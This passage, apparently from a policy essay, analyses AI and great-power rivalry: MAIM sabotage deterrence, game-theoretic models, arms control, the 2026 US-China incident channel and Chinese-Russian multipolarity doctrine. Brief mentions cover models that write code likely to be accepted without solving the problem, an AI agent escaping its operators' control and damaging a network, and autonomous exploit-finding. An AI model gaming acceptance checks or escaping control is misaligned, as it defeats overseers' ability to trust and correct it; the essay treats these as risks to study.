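Computer security is an early test of whether a technical lead becomes national power. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. But the developers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all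 of 2025, and those fixes protect Firefox users in every country. A country that is behind in AI can also learn from other people's fixes. Bogaart and colleagues found that China's GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users.

Codebreaking might give the leading country a bigger advantage. Suppose that an American company's AI found a mathematical weakness in a widely used encryption method, and that the company told only the US government. Washington could read its rivals' messages until they found the weakness or learned that it existed. They could then switch to a different method, though Washington could still read any messages it had already stored. The United States would have a head start of uncertain length, which would come closer to dominance only if other countries could not fix the weakness by changing their software.

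### Whether a dominant AI power would keep the peace

In Wohlforth's theory, one dominant power prevents great wars because other governments can see that they would lose. But a lead in AI is hard to show. An army can parade its missiles, but if it proves that it has learned to find enemy submarines, it warns the enemy to hide them better. Secrecy is also the leader's main protection against copying, but it makes the lead less visible, and a rival that underestimates the lead may decide to fight.

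Aschenbrenner's deal with China has a related problem. He would offer it once the United States was clearly going to win. But he also writes that the incentives for first strikes will at first be "tremendous", and that a country about to fall behind for good will want to disable its rival's data centres while it still can. The evidence that would persuade China to negotiate would also show that it had little time left to strike. Some strategists hope that the threat of such sabotage will stop anyone from seeking dominance.

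A dominant country's restraint is no easier to guarantee now than it was after the Cold War. The United States was at war with Iraq in early 1991 and fought often over the next two decades. Amodei would like an "eternal 1991", a phrase that Katzke and Futerman say would give China and Russia clear reason to worry.

A coalition might restrain its leader, at least while the leader needed Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. But its members would have to trust one another. Forethought gives the example of 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Countries that expected this might refuse to join unless a shared ideology or a binding commitment reassured them.

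Amodei has since written more about restraint at home. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he argued in January 2026 that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic opponents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he warned that a fully automated drone army might carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse, and proposed that courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons. Such rules would also matter abroad, because a government that needs volunteers and has to explain casualties to voters has more reason to avoid war than one with an army of machines.

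If Fearon is right, the countries most exposed to a dominant AI power would be those without nuclear weapons, the states that Monteiro expected a sole superpower to fight. Amodei's offer of shared benefits could win many of them over. But he also hopes that the coalition will provide information that autocrats can't block, and imagines everyone having an AI that is superhumanly good at helping dissidents bring down dictators. Aschenbrenner would promise China's rulers that nobody would interfere in their affairs, but they would have little reason to believe this if the same coalition was giving their citizens Amodei's AI.

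## Deterrence and agreements between two AI powers

If neither the United States nor China pulls far ahead, each will have to live with the other's AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union lived with each other's nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet governments relied on forces that could retaliate after an attack, limits on weapons, inspections, a hotline, rules for their navies, a dividing line in Europe and control over their allies. American strategists have proposed AI versions of several of these measures. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up one of them, a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

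### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack could expect to be destroyed in return.

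The argument is that a government would have a strong reason to stop a rival that was close to building superintelligence, by anything from covert interference to an open attack on data centres. If the rival kept control of the system, it might gain weapons that nobody could resist. If it lost control, the system might threaten every country. Since each government would know that the other reasons this way, neither would expect a bid for dominance to succeed, and so neither would make one.

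In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such projects are easy to disrupt. Their enormous data centres give off too much heat to put underground easily, their chips come through a fragile supply chain, and most AI companies have weak security. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. Governments would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate, respond mildly at first and more severely later, and avoid protecting their data centres in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. In time, agreed inspections could supplement spying.

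Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government acts first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb project in the 1940s, even though the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate in that way.

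### Credibility, thresholds and poor intelligence

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised MAIM soon after its publication, and Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Smaller disruptions are more credible, but they might only delay a rival willing to start again elsewhere.

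The RAND researchers also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 10 to a government, stopping is worth 0 and sabotage works with probability *q*. If sabotage leaves the government no worse off than stopping, continuing is worth 10(1 − *q*), which is better than stopping unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage leaves it 2 worse off than stopping, continuing is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, and the threat deters only when *q* is above about 83%.

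Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping all progress, because it can steer a government towards less dangerous methods. The same arithmetic supports them. If the rival would tolerate a slower, safer programme worth 6, the government should prefer that programme whenever 10(1 − *q*) is less than 6, or when sabotage has more than a 40% chance of working. A threat against one method is therefore much more likely to succeed than a threat against all AI development.

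Governments would still have to agree on where the forbidden method begins. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the proposal falls short of the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a line can be useful without being precise. For example, American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested that threshold.

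That example is of limited help, because a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid is sudden and visible, whereas AI companies automate their research gradually. A laboratory where AI does 60% of the research may look much like one where it does 90%. Fully automated research is a clearer line, but the most dangerous stage might already have begun by the time a rival could confirm that a laboratory had crossed it. Critics have suggested that this stage could last only days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years.

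Confirming a rival's progress would be difficult at any pace of development. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are an incomplete guide to progress, since a new training method can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. A rival would also have to monitor at least a dozen American laboratories that work on frontier models, some at several sites. Spying to track a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its secrets, so monitoring could itself provoke a crisis.

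Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if real attempts at dominance were rare. Suppose a rival makes such an attempt in 2% of years, and an intelligence agency detects 90% of attempts but raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Only about 16% of its alarms would be real (0.018 out of 0.116), so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking an ordinary project.

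Arnold describes how this uncertainty could reinforce itself. A government that expects its rival to panic may strike first, which is a new form of Schelling's problem of crisis instability. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments could sabotage each other without a doctrine. But a doctrine that makes sabotage a normal response encourages each government to prepare for it, and those preparations may frighten the other.

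Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on a victim knowing who sabotaged its project, because the risk of losing the project deters governments anyway. This argument does not cover the small disruptions they want governments to use as warnings. A government that blames a failed training run on a software error will not take it as a warning from Beijing or Washington.

### Whether to protect data centres

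Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when nuclear peace rested on the ability of both the United States and the Soviet Union to survive a first strike and retaliate. He would therefore make AI systems harder to attack. Under his alternative, *Resilient Equilibrium*, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, improve its intelligence on foreign AI, and protect data centres by dispersing, hiding and hardening them. It would also prepare power grids, hospitals and other essential services to keep working during an attack or an AI accident.

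Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy also puts resilience ahead of winning the race, but it does not try to slow the race down. They want the United States to be able to get through the transition to AGI without a strategic disaster, whoever is ahead. They would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as these appeared. If the United States could survive being second for a while, its leaders would have less reason to panic at news of a Chinese breakthrough.

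Cold War strategists wanted missiles to be safe from attack, but many of them wanted cities to stay exposed, so that neither side could start a war and escape the consequences. That was part of the case for limiting missile defences. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller in effect treat data centres like missiles, because they think everyone is safer when nobody can destroy them. Hendrycks and Khoja treat data centres more like cities, whose exposure helps to deter both sides.

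The right comparison depends on what a protected data centre could produce. If it could produce a system able to dominate the world, protecting it would remove a rival's last means of preventing that. If Fearon is right that even superintelligence could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, a protected data centre threatens a rival much less, and resilience is the better policy. Mazarr's case also depends on progress being gradual. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment gives one country complete dominance. If AI research suddenly became automated and very fast, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep.

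### Root's model of two players

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine what the United States and China would do if each followed its own interests. Its first model is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries would see the most economic growth if they cooperated, but sabotage is the better choice for each whatever the other does, so both choose it. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

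The payoffs below are invented to illustrate a game of this kind. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Root then adds powerful new weapons that might follow an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. He finds that each addition makes competition more intense and the situation less stable.

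The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition usually helps cooperation by letting each player punish cheating in the next round. With the payoffs above, two players who cooperate until one of them cheats can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one in three. But if cheating once could bring a breakthrough worth 10 instead of 4, that chance would have to be at least 78%, because a player who might win the whole contest in one round has little reason to fear punishment in the next.

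Root's last extension is more hopeful. It adds accumulating dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, loss of control over it and its spread to other actors, which he finds could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation. If each country that chooses sabotage in the illustrative game adds a shared danger that lowers both payoffs by *d*, then sabotaging a cooperative rival yields 4 − *d*, while cooperating yields 3. Against a rival that sabotages, sabotage yields 1 − 2*d* and cooperation yields −*d*. Cooperation is better in both cases when *d* is above 1.

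The model explains why beliefs about danger matter so much, but it cannot be used to estimate how large the danger is. It also treats each power as a single decision-maker, whereas a real American president has to deal with several AI companies. Chinese leaders may not share American leaders' estimates of any of the payoffs.

### Why AI resists ordinary arms control

Even if both governments wanted to limit AI, they would have trouble writing a treaty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need special facilities that have few uses and that other countries can observe. AI is used throughout the civilian economy and the armed forces, and its military and civilian versions often work the same way. To tell whether a model helped companies manage deliveries or helped an army supply an invasion, an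 inspector might have to examine the model, its data and its users. Neither government would willingly show its rival so many military and commercial secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI, instead of limiting AI itself. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and require military systems to have features such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Inspectors could then look for those features without searching the whole economy. Companies would have reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems and help with the cost of following the rules, and companies that stayed out could lose access to valuable markets.

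These incentives work better for companies than for armies. A general may gain by running a military program on unmarked civilian hardware, where an enemy is less likely to look for it or attack it. Cartel members also have a reason to cheat, and here cheating might bring a military advantage as well as money. The scheme would not by itself settle the worry behind MAIM. If a company trained a very powerful general model, the model would be neither a weapon nor an ordinary consumer product, and both governments would still want to know what it could do.

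### Long uncertainty or too much speed

Sarah Kreps fears a long wait for AGI, while Miles Brundage fears a fast race, partly because they expect very different timetables. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. She compares the wait to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty helped bring the United States and the Soviet Union into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. That would leave governments too little time to prepare. Progress during 2026 has been much closer to his forecast than to hers.

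Kreps also expects AGI to help keep the peace. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade might affect an opponent's politics, or how an opponent might interpret a military exercise. If the two sides' forecasts partly agreed, the governments would be less likely to misread each other. This seems possible for public events such as sanctions. It is less convincing in a crisis, when each government would withhold secret information from a joint simulation and might suspect the other of tampering with the results.

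Brundage thinks that cutting corners on safety is especially risky with AI, because developers train the systems on more data than people can review and do not fully understand how they work. He notes that some systems write code that is likely to be accepted but does not solve the problem. A similar failure in a military system could start a conflict.

Kreps mainly compares fast, open development with slow, secret development, while Brundage compares a fast race without common rules with one in which countries adopt and verify strict safety standards. Both therefore want governments to be able to see more of what their rivals are doing. Kreps suggests starting with published test results, estimates of computing power and energy use, and hardware audits. These are more realistic than full inspections because none requires access to a model's parameters, but Arnold's objection that such measures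 can miss a new training method still applies.

A wargame with 580 players, published in 2023 by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues, offers some evidence on whether uncertainty leads to attack. Some teams had a secret cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command systems, and some learned that their own systems were vulnerable. Fear about their own weaknesses did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because teams that trusted their cyber weapon were more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to automate nuclear launches or let lower-ranking officers order them.

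This result counts partly against Kreps, because misplaced certainty did more harm than doubt. It also raises a concern about MAIM, which depends on each government being confident that it can sabotage the other. But the players faced no real deaths, so the game is a poor test of whether a president whose country had just been attacked would act out of anger as well as fear.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised an American government during an AGI crisis. Their willingness to endanger crisis stability depended on how large an advantage they thought the first country to reach AGI would have. If the same is true of real officials, persuading both governments that they could survive reaching AGI second could do as much to keep the peace as a treaty.

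### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House in September 2026. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Trump posted beforehand that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", suggesting he still opposed new restrictions. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". It was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

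Both governments then published short statements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government called it AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two governments may mean the same thing, but the different wording could cause an argument about which incidents the channel covers.

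The written passages do not define an incident, name the officials who would answer a call or require companies to report anything. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. A channel that did this would do more than the original hotline, which carried messages once a crisis had begun. China's foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

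The next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, produced larger promises but less in writing. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

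Trump also said the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. China's account of the talks repeated the general phrase about human control. The leaders did put other promises in writing that week, when Trump, Xi and Putin issued their declaration on nuclear risks.

Kennedy's private promise to remove missiles from Turkey shows that a spoken understanding can still be useful if both leaders want to keep it. But that promise covered fifteen missiles at known sites, so Khrushchev could check whether they were gone. The phrase "major military actions" could mean anything from a nuclear launch to a raid by a swarm of drones. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a computer's list is involved but may be doing little more than pressing a button. An army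 could also keep a person in charge during an inspection, then change the software when war began.

A narrower written promise would be easier to use. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can fully verify that promise either, but officers on both sides know which decision it covers. It also serves both governments' interests, because neither wants the other's software error to start a war between them.

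### What the Cold War mechanisms can do for AI

The incident channel is the easiest mechanism to adapt. If a Chinese AI agent escaped its operators' control and damaged an American network, China could use the channel to tell the United States that nobody had ordered an attack. The message would help only if China found out in time, admitted the mistake and was believed. The channel would be less useful during a fight between automated systems, which could do serious damage before an official could read a message.

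The two governments might build trust by following the example of the naval agreement of 1972. Their military officers could meet every year to discuss incidents involving drones or cyber operations, even when relations were bad. They could also agree to avoid a few acts, such as interfering with nuclear command systems. Cyber operations may be harder to trace than incidents at sea, where a captain could see which ship was causing trouble. An intruder in a computer network may leave no clear sign of its nationality, and a company or criminal group may control it.

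Spheres of influence help less with AI than they did in the Cold War, when Soviet and American armies stood on opposite sides of a line in Germany, because a model trained in one country can run in a hundred others. Kazakhstan has joined both the American and the Chinese AI organisations, and Taiwan's status is in dispute.

| Cold War mechanism | Does it suit AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Second-strike forces | In part | Nuclear retaliation still deters the gravest attacks. Backup data centres could keep an AI programme alive, but a surviving model may be too weak to threaten a better one. |
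| Limits on weapons | No | Governments can count chips, but better training methods get more out of each chip, and armies and businesses can use the same models. |
| Verification | In part | Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what the chips are computing. Inspectors who could find out would also see commercial and military secrets. |
| Hotline | Yes | Leaders still need a quick way to explain accidents. The 2026 incident channel needs agreed definitions and officials who will answer. |
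| Incidents at Sea agreement | In part | Regular meetings about complaints would work for AI. Rules of behaviour are harder to enforce when an attacker can hide its identity. |
| Spheres of influence | No | Models and cyberattacks cross borders easily, and many countries deal with both powers. |
| Control over allies | In part | The United States can withhold chips and closed models. Nobody can recall open-weight models. |

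## Chinese and Russian doctrine of a multipolar world

China's government negotiates with the United States as one of two AI powers, but for almost thirty years Chinese and Russian leaders have said that the world is becoming multipolar and that everyone should welcome this. They use the word partly to count great powers, as political scientists do, and partly to demand that no country or small group of countries run the world.

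### Primakov and the 1997 declaration

Yevgeny Primakov, who became Russia's foreign minister in 1996 and its prime minister in 1998, made multipolarity an aim of Russian foreign policy. Russia had lost the Soviet Union's allies and much of its economic strength, and Primakov wanted it to keep a great power's influence. He looked for partners who also disliked American predominance, and in 1998 he suggested a strategic triangle of Russia, China and India. He did not want a complete break with the West, because Russia needed Western loans.

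On 23 April 1997, Presidents Boris Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin signed the *Russian-Chinese Joint Declaration on a Multipolar World* in Moscow. They described a "positive trend towards a multipolar world" and promised to promote it. The description was premature, since no state was then close to matching the United States.

The two presidents objected to hegemony and to "bloc politics". The second complaint was mainly about NATO, which was about to invite former Soviet allies to join. They expected developing countries to help bring about the new order as their share of the world economy grew. They also said their partnership was not directed against anyone. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia, China Find A Cause Against West*, a senior Russian official said the two countries would not confront the United States "in every instance".

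### What Moscow and Beijing each mean

The two governments later promoted separate slogans. PISM's *A Strategic Partnership with Borders*, a Polish study of their joint documents, notes that as late as 2022 Russia endorsed China's "community for the common future of humanity" while China endorsed Russia's "just and multipolar order". In 2023 and 2024 they again set a multipolar world as a common goal, though in general terms.

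Russia's fullest statement of this doctrine is the Foreign Policy Concept that President Vladimir Putin approved in March 2023. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) describes a "more equitable multipolar world order" as already forming, with Russia as one of the sovereign centres of world development and a special mission to maintain the global balance of power. AKM's *Vladimir Putin approved a new concept of Russia's foreign policy* lists principles for the new order, including the sovereign equality of states, non-interference in their internal affairs and the supremacy of international law. But Russia also claimed a right to use force to prevent an attack, not just to repel one. OSW, a Warsaw research centre, considers that claim contrary to international law in *An anti-colonial alliance with the Global South* (2023).

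China's leaders have called for an "equal and orderly" multipolar world since December 2023. Foreign minister Wang Yi explained in March 2024 that "equal" means every country has the same rights, opportunities and rules, whatever its size, and "orderly" means all countries obey the UN Charter and do not split into blocs. Because this definition concerns rights and procedures, the world could become more multipolar without any state growing stronger, if the strong states gave the others a larger say. Even a world with only two great powers could in principle meet the definition.

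Putin and Xi Jinping signed a new declaration on multipolarity in Beijing on 20 May 2026, days after President Trump visited the city. The Russian and Chinese versions differ slightly. The Russian text, published in English in Lottaz's *Russia & China issue Declaration on Multipolarity* (2026), describes Russia and China as "important centres of power" and the world as moving towards a long-term state of "polycentricity". The Chinese text, published with an English translation as Xinhua's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, describes them as "important forces" and the world as "gradually" moving towards multipolarity.

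The differences in wording fit each country's position, though some may be stylistic. Russia wants recognition as a centre of power because its economy and AI industry do not establish it as one. China's strength is obvious, and drawing attention to it could alarm its neighbours.

Both governments also say that all states are equal, yet in the declaration they ask large states not to abuse their advantages and to accept a "special responsibility", which implies a special rank. Russia has long claimed such a rank among its neighbours, which is hard to reconcile with those countries' right to choose their own partners.

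### The doctrine in AI policy

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. The Chinese government proposed that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposed exclusive groups and barriers in the AI supply chain, which was plainly a complaint about American policy. It also wanted developing countries to have a larger voice and supported discussions at the UN about an international AI institution.

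In July 2025 China proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states.

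Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists all eight. Xinhua reported that there were 38 founding members by 9 November. China's legislature had approved the agreement three days earlier, making China the first country to ratify it. The foreign ministry's spokesman said China was still working to get the organisation running. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by a European liaison office for technical standards, notes that WAICO's leadership and governance were unsettled. WAICO has a seat and members, but it has not yet shown that it can produce rules that anyone follows.

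In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, given at the World AI Conference the day after the signing, Xi (2026) said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He asked governments to encourage open-source AI, keep AI under human control and stop overstretching the idea of national security. In the full Chinese text, Xi calls for multilateralism, which means that many states make decisions together, but never uses the word for multipolarity. Two AI powers could agree to make decisions with other states without any of those states becoming an AI power.

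Xi's offers were also modest. China will provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, set up AI application centres with six regional and international groups, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. If about 130 developing countries shared the training places equally, each could send around eight people a year. Xi did not promise chips or data centres, which a country would need to build its own frontier models.

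BRICS, which Brazil, Russia, India and China founded and which has since expanded to include Iran, Indonesia and several others, takes a similar line. In a July 2025 statement on AI governance, its leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of global rule-making and stressed the needs of developing countries. BRICS gives its members more influence in debates over rules, but it does not make them a joint AI power, because they did not pool their chips or agree to build a frontier model together.

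Russia has used these groups to find partners. In December 2024 Putin announced an AI alliance with organisations from BRICS and other countries, and he soon told his government and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops AI, to work more closely with China. Russia also signed the agreement to join WAICO, an AI organisation based in Shanghai, as did five other former Soviet republics: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

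### A bipolar world and a missing pole

Yan Xuetong, a scholar of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has argued since 2019 that the world is bipolar. He thinks that only China and the United States are strong enough to count as superpowers, and that they compete mainly over technology. He expects most countries to side with the United States on some issues and with China on others, instead of forming two fixed camps in another Cold War. He also expects an uneasy peace between the two superpowers, because nuclear weapons should prevent a direct war.

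Yan's account fits AI in 2026 better than his government's does. China and the United States have the most advanced models, and countries such as Kazakhstan deal with both. The official doctrine could still be right about the future if other countries catch up, and it could be right about the economy or nuclear weapons, where there are more leading states. But if the Chinese government called the world bipolar, it would be telling India, Brazil and Russia that they are not leading powers, and inviting them to balance against China as a superpower.

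Russia claims to be a pole but has little frontier AI. Putin said in November 2025 that Russia could not allow itself to become critically dependent on foreign AI systems. Yet T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its T-Pro 2.0 model on Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Later versions may depend on what Alibaba chooses to release, though this does not let China turn off the existing model.

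Polish analysts doubt that Russia's partnership with China is leading to a world of equals. PISM finds that Chinese phrases and policy initiatives dominate the two countries' joint statements. OSW thinks they are working towards an order centred on China, with Russia as its supporting partner. If that is right, Russia is helping to replace one leading state with another. Russian leaders may accept this because they see the United States as the more immediate threat, and because China does not ask them to change how they govern.

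### What the two governments want

One explanation for the doctrine is that China and Russia really want power to be spread among many states. In China's case, the best evidence is its open-weight models, which put near-frontier AI outside its own control.

But the companies that release these models have commercial reasons to do so. A company that is behind can win users by giving its model away, and make it harder for the leader to charge high prices. China's commitment to openness will be harder to keep if a Chinese company takes the lead, because releasing its models would then share its advantage with American competitors as well as developing countries.

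China's export policy is evidence against its having a general preference for dispersed power. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and on some foreign products that contained them. Buyers who wanted the materials for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses would have needed case-by-case approval. China had objected to this kind of barrier in its 2023 initiative. After Xi reached a deal with Trump, China suspended the new rules for a year, although they would have affected companies in many other countries too. The rules show that China will use its power over a supply chain when it has it, even if one can defend them as retaliation for American controls.

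A desire to weaken American leadership explains more of this conduct. Open models reduce what the United States gains by withholding its own, and common technical standards could help Chinese suppliers abroad. China still deals with Washington, however. Xi discussed AI with Trump in September and November 2026 and agreed to a communication channel between the two governments. In practice, China treated Russia as a pole in nuclear affairs but not in AI. When Putin joined Xi and Trump in Shenzhen, the three leaders issued a declaration about nuclear weapons, but American officials described the understanding on military AI as one between Trump and Xi.

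The doctrine is also an appeal to developing countries, which best explains WAICO, the training places and the anti-colonial language in both countries' documents. The appeal can be sincere, since China wants customers who can use its technology, and those countries would gain from cheaper models and more trained staff. It can also help China compete with the United States, because each country that adopts Chinese standards becomes harder for Washington to bring into its own group. China's offers so far would help these countries use AI much more than they would help them compete with China in making it.

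Russia's motives are easier to read. It has almost no prospect of leading the world, so it gains if no other country does, and it probably does want several great powers. Its respect for smaller states is more doubtful. *Putin and Xi signed “multipolar world” declaration*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, points out that Russia is itself violating many of the principles in the 2026 declaration, including respect for every state's territorial integrity.

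### How other states have responded

Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference in July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), but only 29 countries had signed the WAICO agreement when it opened. By November, 38 had signed, about a fifth of the UN's members. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among them, but Brazil and Indonesia also signed, so the group is not limited to American adversaries. Georgia joined even though it fought a war with Russia in 2008.

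UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and saying that every nation needs a seat at the table. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. Both descriptions can be true, because WAICO's members accept the UN Charter but UN members outside WAICO will have no vote on its standards.

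Some governments use the word "multipolar" for their own purposes. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, often says that a multipolar world must include a multipolar Asia, an indirect way of rejecting Chinese dominance of the continent. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said in January 2025 that a world with a single power had been an anomaly and that there were again several great powers, including China and, to some extent, Russia. He accepted part of the Chinese and Russian description of the world without endorsing their programme, and concluded that the United States should put its own interests first.

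### Fairer or more peaceful

In their 1997 declaration, Yeltsin and Jiang called for a "peaceful, stable, just and rational" order. They blamed conflict on hegemony and military blocs, and expected peace to come from non-aggression, dialogue and a stronger UN. They did not argue, as Deutsch and Singer did, that a larger number of great powers makes war less likely by dividing states' attention. The most practical measures they mentioned were agreements with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to build confidence and reduce forces along their borders, and such agreements can help however many great powers there are.

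In their 2026 declaration, Putin and Xi say that attempts by some states to run the world alone have failed, but in the same passage they warn of a return to the "law of the jungle". In their view, the world is becoming more dangerous as it becomes multipolar, and states must follow the right principles to make it safe. By calling for an "orderly" multipolar world, China also implies that multipolarity does not bring order by itself.

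One of those principles is that no state may make itself secure at another's expense. The security dilemma makes this principle hard to follow even when no state intends to attack. Russia has cited it to oppose NATO's enlargement. Ukraine could cite it against Russia with at least as much justification, and the declaration contains no provision for anyone to judge between them.

China and Russia recommend a world with several strong states and no opposing blocs. By Wayman's classification, Europe had this arrangement between the First World War and Hitler's rise. It did not last, because one great power set out to overturn the order and the others were slow to ally against it. A rule against blocs can lower tension while every great power is fairly satisfied, but it could also discourage the alliances that weaker states need when a great power is dissatisfied.

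In its 2016 Concept, the Russian government judged the danger of a full-scale war between nuclear powers to be low. OSW notes that it no longer did so in the 2023 Concept, the same document in which it announced that a more equitable multipolar order was taking shape.

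## Many developers: what more capable actors do to the risk

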